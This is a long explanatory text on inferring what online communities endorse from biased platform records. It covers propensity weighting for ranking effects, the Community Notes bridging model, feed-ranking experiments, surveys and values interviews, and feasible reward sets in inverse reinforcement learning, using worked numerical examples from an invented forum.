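A platform that ranks posts can record how likely it was to show each one. Everyone else has to estimate that probability, most convincingly by changing the ranking slightly. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, did this on a live search engine for scientific articles. People rarely look far down a page of results, so a low-ranked article gets few clicks however good it is. To estimate this effect, the search engine spent seven days swapping the top result with one at a random position before showing the page.

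Suppose a result gets 40 clicks per hundred searches at the top and 12 when the swap moves it to fifth place. Because the result is the same, people must look at fifth place only 0.3 times as often as at the top (a relative propensity of 0.3). A click there should therefore count about 3.3 times as much (1/0.3). In the real experiment, the lowest positions had a relative propensity of about 0.12. A ranking learned from the weighted clicks clearly beat the engine's hand-tuned one.

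Joachims and colleagues also used simulated clicks to find out when the method fails. Five times as much data improved the weighted ranking but not the unweighted one, whose errors came from bias rather than too few clicks. With little data, however, the unweighted ranking did better, because a few clicks with very large weights could dominate the weighted one. A click with a propensity of 0.01 counts a hundred times. Analysts often set a floor on propensities, say 0.1, so that no click counts more than ten times. This makes the estimate steadier but brings back some bias. Overestimating a small propensity is also safer than underestimating it.

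The method requires that every case that matters has some chance of entering the record, and that the propensities depend only on things the analyst can observe. The simplest version for clicks also assumes that position affects whether people look at an item but not what they think of it. Joachims and colleagues point out that people may trust a result more because it is at the top, and that a better click model could include this. The assumption is probably even less accurate for feeds, where a post near the top often already has hundreds of angry replies when people see it. In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, hostile opening comments made participants more hostile. Weighting by visibility does not remove that influence from the data.

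An outsider who doesn't know the ranking rule may have to guess its effect. In the invented forum, the feed tripled the visibility of insults, and correcting for that gives an estimate of 31%. An analyst who thought the feed only doubled their visibility would estimate 40%, and one who assumed a factor of five would estimate 21%. Both are closer to 31% than the uncorrected 57% is, so a rough guess can still be useful, but an analyst with no idea of the factor could defend almost any figure between 21% and 57%.

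More data from the same feed may not show whether people responded to a post's content or its position. Many companies correct for the effect of position on clicks with "two-tower" models, in which one part learns how relevant an item is and another learns how much its position helped. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager and Zoeter, 2025) examines when such a model has a unique answer, which it may not if the ranking never moves items between positions. If a feed always put insults at the top and calm comments at the bottom, an analyst could not tell whether insults drew replies because of their content or their position. A longer version of the paper, *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), adds that the ranking that produced the data can also distort these models when their assumptions about clicks are wrong, and offers a weighting scheme that reduces the distortion.

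Platforms also change their rules, as X did in July 2026, and propensities estimated before such a change are out of date after it.

### What no weights can recover

Dividing by people's propensity to post cannot correct for those who never post, because their propensity is zero and they have no posts to weight. Suppose the forum has 1,000 members who write and 9,000 who only read. Even if the analyst knew that exactly 100 of the writers accept insults, the share of all members who accept them could be anywhere from 1%, if no reader does, to 91%, if every reader does. To narrow the range, the analyst has to assume that silent members resemble some group of writers. The obvious choice is the members who write least, but people may keep quiet because the insults put them off, in which case they would be less tolerant than any group that writes.

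Weighting also doesn't correct for how the platform has changed what members write. Suppose the 900 members who reject insults used to put them in 2% of their comments, and years of likes have led them to do it in 10%. An analyst who weights everything correctly still gets 14%, the members' current rate. Without the likes it would have been about 7%, but the analyst can't get that number from the current record, even from a chronological feed.

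The gap between the average insult rate of 14% and the 10% of members who accept insults would remain even in a forum with no ranking, no likes and no silent members. In the invented forum, members who accept insults use them in 50% of their comments and the rest use them in 10%. If those rates were 20% and 5%, an average of 14% would mean that 60% of members accept insults. If both groups insulted people equally often, an average of 14% would be compatible with any level of acceptance.

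A member's posting record doesn't show whether that member approves of insults. Ninety of the light posters each wrote a single comment, which was an insult. Their records make them look like the most hostile people in the forum, yet all of them think insults are wrong. Some people who have never insulted anyone might see nothing wrong with it. A larger sample would make the 14% more precise but wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about how conduct relates to approval.

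### Approval from people who usually disagree

Votes and ratings come closer to approval, but people tend to approve of their own side. If one side is larger or votes more, a count of votes measures its strength. One remedy is to look for approval that crosses the divide. The largest working example is Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, the system X uses to add context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first, a note appeared publicly if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

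$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is a global mean, the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The rater intercept $i_u$ measures how lenient the rater is, and the note intercept $i_n$ measures how helpful people find the note regardless of viewpoint. The factors $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software learns the scale from who has agreed with whom in the past, without labels for which side anyone is on.

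Suppose $\mu$ is 0.5 and all raters are equally lenient ($i_u = 0$). Ninety people with a viewpoint of $+1$ all rate a note helpful, and ten with a viewpoint of $-1$ all rate it unhelpful. A second note is rated helpful by 81 of the 90 and nine of the ten. Both notes have 90% "helpful" ratings and would pass the old rule. But a note intercept of 0 and a note factor of 0.5 fit the first note perfectly, since $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$ for the large camp and $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for the small one. The best fit for the second note is an intercept of 0.4 and a factor of 0. X displays notes with an intercept of at least 0.40, so only the second note qualifies.

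If only one camp has rated a note, the ratings alone can't show whether its appeal is broad or partisan. The designers therefore penalized broad appeal (the intercept) more heavily than partisan appeal (the factor). The fit minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times each squared intercept and 0.03 times each squared factor. When ten people at $+1$ all rate a note helpful, the intercept and factor have to add up to 0.5, and the penalty is smallest with a factor of about 0.42 and an intercept of about 0.08. An intercept that low keeps the note hidden until people on the other side support it too.

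An analyst could fit the same model to likes and dislikes on ordinary comments. A clever insult aimed at one side would get a large factor and a low intercept, however many likes it had. This would help with the problem Milli and colleagues found, that users mainly rejected insults aimed at their own side. If neither side approves of the other's insults, then insults don't have the whole group's approval. But a good joke about the weather would still get a high intercept, just as jokes get high scores on Reddit.

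### How well the rule works

In a survey in December 2021, Twitter users who saw a note selected by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than those who saw no note. For notes selected by the old 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Wojcik and colleagues used this survey to choose among algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In the next survey, which included notes with somewhat lower scores, the reduction was 26%. Democrats rated the new method's notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines' notes, and Republicans rated them about ten points more helpful. In a separate experiment on Twitter, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts that carried them.

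The rule may also have changed the raters. In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared the months before and after Twitter switched rules in February 2022. Raters' estimated viewpoints became less sharply split into two camps, including among people who took part in both periods. The share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, but these followed party lines less closely. Ten outside evaluators gave higher scores to notes from after the change, though with only 160 notes the difference was not statistically significant. Many other things changed on Twitter in those months, so the new rule may not have caused any of these differences.

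If it did, the ratings are less reliable evidence of what people think, because a banner told contributors that the majority no longer decided, which gave them a reason to rate differently without changing their minds. New contributors also have to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) finds that raters in the minority increasingly side with the majority, and suggests that they are anticipating the result. Agreement across groups is strong evidence when people reach it independently, but if the system rewards them for predicting it, some of the agreement comes from the reward, as outrage did in the experiments with likes. The paper proposes judging raters by whether their ratings are stable and informative, so that they could keep disagreeing with the consensus without losing influence.

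Showing a note changes its ratings too. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 437,396 notes, of which 10.0% were ever displayed, and 30.2% of those later lost their status and disappeared. Once a note became visible, it received many more ratings. People whose rating history resembled the note author's became more supportive, and people with opposite histories became more negative. Notes on health and politics were especially likely to disappear. So a note can have cross-group approval one day and lose it the next without anyone changing their view, because different people have now seen it.

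A few heavy users also have a disproportionate say in Community Notes, as they do in an ordinary feed. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, found that about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings and that the most active raters are also the most politically one-sided. When the researchers reran X's published code without the ten most active of its 1.3 million raters, 4,587 of the 152,565 visible notes (3%) no longer qualified to be shown.

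The two corrections could be combined. Schnabel and colleagues fitted a model with the same form as the Community Notes formula, but divided each squared error by the rating's propensity, the probability of observing it. In the version Wojcik and colleagues describe, every rating that passes the filters counts equally. Weighting ratings by propensity would reduce the influence of people who rate constantly, but it would require estimating how likely each rater was to rate each note. That probability varies widely because raters seek out particular authors.

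### The objection that it favors the uncontroversial

A rule that requires opposed groups to agree will produce the fewest results where they disagree most. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) mentions researchers who argue that X's algorithm cannot moderate the most polarized content, perhaps by design. Publication rates by topic are consistent with this. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analyzed 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes. X had published 10.85% of the notes, including 27.2% of those about scams and 22.2% about cryptocurrency, but 7.4% about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. Among published notes, the words most typical of those near the political center included "scam", "giveaway" and "airdrop".

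Notes about immigration might be worse than notes about scams, and we can't rule that out from publication rates. But *Auditing the Auditors* also reports that, after X began to judge contributors by consensus, controversial posts received fewer notes than uncontroversial ones. If volunteers expect notes on controversial posts to fail, they may stop writing them.

How much this matters for inferring norms depends on the question. If a forum's two camps disagree about whether insults are acceptable, the forum has no shared norm about insults, and a method that finds none is right. But an analyst would be wrong to read the absence of cross-group approval as disapproval, or to overlook a norm that one camp holds firmly. An analyst who collected only the norms everyone approves of would find rules against fraud but very little about how to argue.

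A more technical weakness is that the results depend on which disagreements the model measures. X's production models each place people on a single scale, which mostly matches left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second scale, largely independent of the first, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Adding it improved predictions of ratings that were not used to train the model, while adding a third scale helped little. They then looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

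Some of the notes may have been rightly rejected, since people who distrust institutions find them unhelpful whatever their politics. On a single scale, though, the notes look weakly supported by everyone, when one group values them and another doesn't. Similarly, left and right on a forum might agree about insults while old members and newcomers disagree, and an analyst who modeled only politics would miss that division.

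### Feeds built on these corrections

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that used a browser extension to change the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 Americans for up to six months around the 2024 election. One of the five new feeds, Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find valuable. Two others promoted posts that software classified as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.

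Across all five, an index of hostility toward the other party fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences. By itself, Diverse Approval had no significant effect on the index. It used predicted approval, so the result is weak evidence of what approval from real people on both sides would do.

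The other experiment dealt directly with loud minorities and perceived norms. William Brady's team at Northwestern University and a colleague at the University of Chicago recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they randomly assigned each person to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election:

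- An engagement-based feed imitated those of the large platforms.
- A reverse-chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- A "diversified extremity" feed moved super-posters down, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely.

The engagement-based feed increased outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% probably refers to outrage. Only 6% of the 20 million posts the team analyzed were toxic. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

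The weekly surveys also asked people how they thought others in their network felt about toxic posts. People with the engagement-based feed judged this less accurately than those with the diversified feed. The two accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Kellogg Insight reports the opposite, that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. The second version is more likely to be right, because both accounts call the result unexpected and Brady explains it by saying that toxic posts attract pushback, and people who see a lot of fighting conclude that others must disapprove.

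This differs from what Lee and colleagues found, but both results can be true. People can overestimate both how many users post abuse and how many object to it. An analyst could make the same two mistakes by counting insults to estimate what people do and angry replies to estimate what they approve of, since a feed that promotes quarrels shows more insults and more angry replies.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the diversified feed made the difference. Kellogg Insight says the algorithm made no decisions about content and only evened out users' influence, but Northwestern University says it also lowered the chance of seeing toxic posts. Although this may not matter much to users, it matters to an analyst because giving members equal space makes a feed more representative, while hiding insults makes it less so. In the invented forum, equal space would put insults in 14% of what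 people see. If the feed also halved the visibility of insults, they would make up less than 8%, and the forum would look more civil than it is.

Bluesky's users lean left and the study lasted two months, so the results may not carry over to other platforms. None of the feeds significantly changed what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone engaged with toxic posts, so most participants' likes and replies held almost no information about their views on such posts, though they had views when the researchers asked.

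## Adding evidence of what people endorse

Because likes and replies reveal so little about what people approve of, an analyst will usually have to ask them, and the answer depends on the question. Researchers could ask Maria about a sneering post in several ways:

| What researchers collect | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of a post | "Do you want to see posts like this?" | What she wants in her own feed |
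| A judgment of a post | "Is it acceptable to write this to a stranger?" | What she thinks people should do |
| A questionnaire on values | "How important is it to you not to upset people?" | Her general priorities |
| Settings for her feed | A slider for more or fewer respectful posts | The feed she would choose in advance |
| A feedback button | "Disrespectful" beside "Like" | Her judgment of one post, if she bothers to press it |
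| Reasons, in an interview | "What mattered to you when you decided how to answer?" | Why she holds a view, and where it might stop applying |

Only the judgments she gives through the button and the question about what is acceptable are direct evidence about a norm. The other answers can only help explain or predict her view.

### Correcting a large record with a small sample

Platforms cannot interview everyone, but interviewing a few hundred people can show how to interpret millions of recorded actions. In the invented forum, 100 of the 1,000 members accept insults. Those 100 post five insults each, and 90 of the other 900 post one each. An analyst who assumes that everyone who has ever posted an insult approves of insults will count 190 members, or 19%, almost twice the true 10%.

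Now the analyst privately asks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged members, picked at random, whether insults are acceptable. About 53 of the flagged members say yes, and none of the others do. Weighting each group by its share of the membership gives

$$0.19 \times 0.53 + 0.81 \times 0 \approx 0.10$$

The margin of error is about two percentage points, compared with about four if the analyst had ignored the record and surveyed 200 members at random. The record helps because it shows where opinions are likely to differ, so the analyst can survey more of the people whose views are hard to guess. In a real forum, some unflagged members would also accept insults, so the gain would be smaller.

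A sample helps even more with people who never post. When the same forum had 9,000 silent readers, the share of all members who accept insults could have been anywhere from 1% to 91%. Suppose the analyst surveys 200 of those readers, chosen at random, and ten say insults are acceptable. The estimate for the whole forum is then 5.5%, give or take about three points. More posts from the people who already write could not have narrowed the range that much. The calculation assumes that readers who answer the survey resemble those who ignore it.

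The same approach can show what an action means. A platform could ask people about 500 of their replies to sneering posts. If 350 of those replies were objections, a reply to such a post is more likely to signal disapproval than approval, and the platform should stop counting it as a sign of interest. It would have to repeat the survey for other kinds of post and after any large change to the ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly propose small surveys to distinguish wanted from unwanted viewing time.

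### Ranking a feed by values that users choose

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* checked a language model's labels against human judgments before using them to build feeds. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored posts from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 basic values. The researchers compared its scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. On average, the model was 0.95 points away from the human average, while an individual rater was 1.07 points away from the average of the other raters. The model was therefore about as reliable as a single rater.

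Users then give each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more), and the software ranks posts by

$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k v_k$$

where $w_k$ is the user's weight for value $k$ and $v_k$ is how strongly the post expresses it. Suppose Maria gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbor's fundraiser that scores 5 for caring and 0 for power gets 5 points. A boastful post that scores 1 for caring and 6 for power gets $1 - 3 = -2$, so it appears further down.

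In the first experiment, 141 people completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own Twitter feed, one in the platform's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set how much weight each value got. They recognized the feed ranked by their settings 72.6% of the time if they had changed one slider, and 61.5% if they had changed more than one.

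These results show that the settings had a visible effect, but not that people endorsed the feeds they got. Each person also used the sliders in only one session. Among the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders, the settings correlated with the questionnaire answers at 0.39 on average. People evidently want a feed that resembles their general values, but only loosely. Someone who cares a great deal about safety, for example, may not want to read about burglaries.

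A more basic limitation of the method for inferring norms is that Schwartz treats values as priorities that hold across situations, whereas norms depend on the situation. Two people who both rate respect highly may disagree about whether mocking a senator is disrespectful.

The scoring also doesn't distinguish posts that contradict a value from posts that have nothing to do with it. Both get 0, so an insult and a weather report would score the same for respect. Maria could use the respect slider to move considerate posts up, but not to rank insults below weather reports. In the first experiment, respect (avoiding upsetting or harming people) was the only one of the 19 values for which people picked the right feed less than half the time, at 47.1%. Only 17 people saw a feed ranked by it, so the figure is imprecise. Respect may be hard to spot in a post because it often consists of not saying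 something.

### What people would put in someone else's feed

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar ones in their ideal feed. They engaged about as much with unreliable sources as with reliable ones, but gave the reliable ones significantly more coins.

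The study doesn't show how common this gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one. Each of the 20 participants chose a fictional user (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said what values should guide that person's feed, and then built the feed from 15 posts. The researchers used fictional users partly so that participants would feel less need to make themselves look good. Using fictional users also changed the question from what participants liked to what a feed ought to contain, which is closer to a norm.

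Eleven participants mentioned accuracy, nine mentioned informative content and five mentioned entertainment. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but might stir up hostility between the parties. A click could not have recorded that conflict, whatever the participant decided. The finished feeds resembled a ranking by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did.

They also contained about as much material from both political sides as the engagement ranking did. But Milli and colleagues' participants favored their own side when they rated tweets one at a time. People may be more even-handed when they design a whole feed for somebody else. However, the researchers in the feed-design study had deliberately supplied a balanced set of posts, and 20 people are too few to be sure.

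Four participants built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, reasoning as a social media company would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which news sources were reliable. An analyst who saw only their feeds would have mistaken this lack of knowledge for a preference for controversy.

### Showing a judgment beside the likes

A platform could also show a judgment of quality next to the number of likes. *Beyond Likes* (Wu and Zhao, 2025) tested this with 496 Americans, who chose which of four real Reddit comments they would most like to post under a question about politics or society. Two had many upvotes but a low "expert score", and the other two had few upvotes but a high score. GPT-4o assigned the expert scores by judging how well each comment fitted ideas from positive psychology, such as kindness and support for others.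 The table shows how often people chose a comment with a high expert score.

| Scores that participants saw | Chose a comment with a high expert score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Upvotes only | 50.9% |
| Expert score only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Adding the expert score to the upvotes raised the share by 17.6 percentage points. (The paper gives this gain as 32.6 points, but that is the difference between showing only the expert score and showing only the upvotes.) However, the share with both scores was not statistically different from the share with neither. The expert score only undid the effect of the upvotes, and hiding the upvotes would have worked as well.

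The experiment also shows that choices can be misleading evidence of approval. The same comments received 51% or 84% of choices depending on the number beside them, so people's choices partly reflected what they thought others valued. Researchers who want to know what someone endorses should ask before showing any scores. The expert score is not evidence of what users endorse, because a language model produced it from criteria that Wu and Zhao selected.

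### Inferring motives from patterns

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to infer people's motives from patterns in their behavior, without having to ask them. Software takes screenshots of someone's computer use for several days, and a language model turns them into factual observations. A second model groups observations that form a recurring pattern or seem to conflict, and proposes a motive for each group. One observation can belong to several groups. The model then repeats the process on the proposed motives from different days, to find those that last.

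In one example, a student asks a chatbot to make her paper more theoretical, then rejects the new draft as "too pretentious". The model infers that she wants to seem sophisticated but worries about being hard to understand, which neither message alone would have suggested.

Nine people rated such statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3, along with statements from an older method that mostly reports facts. They rated the new statements more revealing (1.17 against −0.37) and slightly less accurate (1.30 against 1.72), though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. In a second study, 12 people rated actions that an AI assistant proposed. Actions based on inferred motives addressed the participants' underlying needs better (4.60 out of 7 against 3.84) and were just as useful for the immediate task.

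The model mistakenly classified one man's cooking with friends as bad for him because it took time from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but didn't consider this a problem. Another participant's results were skewed because the software had recorded her activity only during spring break.

The man's objection illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behavior alone cannot reveal values. The model's conclusion relied on an assumption about what people ought to want, in this case that research matters more than friends. Maria's behavior might suggest a motive if she replied only to sneers about her home town and often deleted angry drafts. The analyst should treat that motive as a guess and ask her about it. Her answer would be stronger evidence than the guess, although people can accept a flattering or vague description of themselves that isn't true.

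### What people get wrong about themselves

People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, a tendency called social desirability bias. The young adults may have given coins to reliable news because a researcher would see the result. Private answers and fictional users reduce this bias but don't remove it.

Even sincere people may not know what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI help them write. The emails varied in urgency, the effort needed to write them, the importance of the sender and whether they were routine. Afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor on average, but in their 750 choices urgency had almost no effect and effort mattered most.

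The researchers then tried to predict the choices with different weights for the four factors. Weights based on what people said predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, equal weights 58.9%, and weights based on behavior 61.3%. Self-reports were therefore slightly worse than no information about the factors' importance. Lai and colleagues overstate the result when they describe a complete inversion of preferences, because participants barely distinguished urgency from effort when ranking them. On a scale where 1 is most important, the average ranks were 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort.

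The reasons people gave depended heavily on when they were asked. Urgency was the theme of 20% of the reasons they gave immediately after a choice, but it appeared in 66% of their reflections at the end. Researchers who want to know why Maria answered a post should therefore ask her soon afterwards.

This study is about what causes people's choices, not which norms they endorse. Maria may be wrong about why she insulted the stranger and still know that she thinks insults are wrong. Lai and colleagues also judged self-reports by how well they predicted behavior. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, but it would be a poor test of whether people endorse a norm, since people often break norms they believe in.

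Milli and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences can also lead to echo chambers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far users can turn a value up or down, for example by keeping each feed within the usual range for all users. Another suggestion is to add posts that express opposing values but that many people still appreciate. Either would give people a feed somewhat different from the one they asked for.

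Answers that the feed has influenced are harder to correct for. Someone who overestimates how many users post abuse, as Lee and colleagues' participants did, may come to think that insults are acceptable and say so even in a private survey. An interviewer can ask why and, if the person answers "because everyone here does it", give the real figure and ask again whether insults are acceptable. A changed answer would suggest that the first one was based on a mistake about other people. If the answer stayed the same, the analyst would have better grounds for treating it as the person's own view.

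### The argument for norms over preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's reasons matter for more than catching mistakes, and that preferences are the wrong thing to infer. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reason, so it offers little guidance about new situations. For example, Maria may prefer a calm reply to an insulting one because she thinks insults are cruel, or because she thinks they make her side look bad. These reasons lead to different judgments about an insult that nobody on the other side will ever read.

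Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling a decision in three stages. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty, loyalty and kindness. They then weigh these standards against each other as far as they can, and finally they act. The second stage sometimes fails. For example, a person choosing between a poor democracy and a rich dictatorship may be unable to say that either is better or that they are equally good. A reward function cannot represent this inability to compare, because it gives every option a number.

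Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that including honesty, loyalty and kindness as features in a reward function helps, but they see two problems with it. It still assumes that people can always trade one value off against another. Also, many values are not features that a program can read directly from an action. Judging whether a reply was helpful, for example, requires working out what the other person was trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information to learn such concepts, and suggest that language models could supply an approximate understanding of them from text.

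They also suggest "resource rationality" as a better behavior model for the first part of the problem. In this model, people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so many apparent biases are reasonable shortcuts. An analyst can use it to guess in a principled way which mistakes people are likely to make, and to justify giving more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. The model is still an assumption about how people turn values into behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that some such assumption is necessary.

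When people rate an AI's answers, they usually judge how well each one meets a particular standard, such as following instructions. Developers then often combine these ratings as if they were overall preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. Suppose 90 members of a forum enjoy watching 10 others get insulted. Each spectator gains 1 and each target loses 5. Adding up preferences gives $90 - 50 = 40$, so by this approach the insults should continue. But if the members had to agree on a rule that everyone could accept, the 10 targets would have good reason to reject a rule that allows the insults, and many spectators might too if they thought they could be next.

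Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask what standards AI systems should follow, whereas someone inferring norms may want to know what standards a group already has. Some groups approve of insulting outsiders, and a rule that everyone affected could accept would differ from that norm, though it would probably be better. The paper is a broad philosophical argument with no experiment, so it doesn't show that people could reach such agreements in practice.

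### Building a moral graph

A trial with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, gives some idea of how people might be brought to agree. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked them what a chatbot should consider when answering a difficult question. Participants chose among questions from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone who wanted to know about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

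The researchers define a value as a set of things a person attends to when choosing, because doing so is part of living well. If you are picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you check that it is open, but that is only a practical requirement. Looking for a place where the two of you can talk intimately reflects a value. The procedure has four steps:

1. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews each participant. If someone offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asks about choices they have made themselves, or about someone they admire, and what that person would pay attention to.
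2. The chatbot summarizes the answer on a "values card", which the participant can edit. The researchers merge duplicates.
3. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
4. If most participants who judged a change agree that it was a gain in wisdom, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the "moral graph".

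To find the leading values in each context, they use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A card scores well if arrows lead to it from other cards that score well. Suppose arrows lead from three cards to card A, and one arrow leads from A to card D. A has the most incoming arrows, but D has the highest PageRank score. In the usual version of PageRank, each card passes on 85% of its score. If a card with no incoming arrows has a score of 1, then A has $1 + 0.85 \times 3 = 3.55$, and D has $1 + 0.85 \times 3.55 \approx 4.02$. D ranks first because people judged it wiser than A, which they had judged wiser than the other three cards.

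Participants took about 15 minutes, and 97% finished with a values card. The graph contained 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% considered the graph fair even if their own value did not win. "Informed Autonomy", a card from a woman who had considered an abortion, rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance.

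The agreement is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 influenced so much of the process. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, proposed which values to compare and wrote stories meant to make each change seem plausible. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias. They could test for it by writing an equally persuasive story about the opposite change and seeing whether participants rejected it. There is also little evidence for each arrow. If 500 people judged three stories each, they made about 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per arrow on average. One mistaken arrow can greatly change a card's score. Without the arrow from A to D, for example, card D would have had the lowest score possible.

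The method also avoids some conflicts instead of resolving them. Many disagreements disappeared once people explained the concern behind a slogan or recognized that two values suited different situations. In about 4% of cases, neither solution was available, and the researchers left the conflict out of the graph. Two people who both care about a frightened girl's well-being can still disagree about whether abortion is wrong.

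Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish the values they collect from norms, but researchers could adapt their interview to study norms. They could ask forum members what people should consider before answering a stranger who has insulted their town. Maria might say that she looks for a way to defend the town without humiliating anyone. Her card would record why she objects to insults, and it might help researchers predict what she would think of sarcasm or a public correction.

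Compared with a survey, the arrows in the resulting graph would be better evidence of which standards members might adopt after hearing each other's reasons. They would not show how many members object to insults today. The researchers reject voting, averaging and the search for common ground that Community Notes relies on, because they think these methods favor middling views over the wisest ones. A value that only a few members hold could therefore rank first. A private survey of a random sample would be better evidence of the forum's current norm.

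## Testing an inferred norm before and after a model is trained on it

After an analyst corrects a record and surveys some of the people behind it, a developer may want to train a chatbot or ranking system on the inferred norm. Any mistake in that norm would then affect every conversation or feed. Before training, the analyst can look for mistakes by reporting every value that fits the data, trying the method on simulated users, and checking the norm where people face different incentives. Several products and experiments from 2025 show what can go wrong after training.

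### Reporting every value that fits the data

Most inference methods return a single answer, even if others fit the data equally well. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep all the answers that fit and call them the feasible reward set. The analyst declares a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behavior. The method then discards every reward function under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit:

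$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{k=1}^{K} \left\{ r : \max_{d}\, r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k \right\}$$

Here $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $d_k$ is how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each situation, with later actions given less weight. The product $r \cdot d_k$ is the reward this behavior earns, the maximum is the reward the best behavior would earn, and $\epsilon_k$ is the declared limit. The intersection $\bigcap$ contains only the reward functions that pass for all $K$ demonstrators.

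Consider again the user who picks the angry post 80% of the time when the interface pushes it, and 35% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose one kind of post is worth exactly one unit more to this user, and the analyst wants to know which. With the push, the user loses an average of 0.2 units per choice if they prefer anger and 0.8 if they prefer calm. Without it, the losses are 0.65 and 0.35. The answer depends on the limits that the analyst declares:

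| Limit with the push | Limit without the push | Preferences that fit both records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Anger or calm |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | Calm |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Anger |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | None |

If opposite preferences both fit, the data don't show which one people hold, and a developer should not train on either. If no preference fits, at least one assumption is wrong. A limit may be too strict, or the demonstrators may not share the same values, though the method assumes they do. In a forum where 100 members accept insults and 900 reject them, it might be that no preference fits only because the members disagree.

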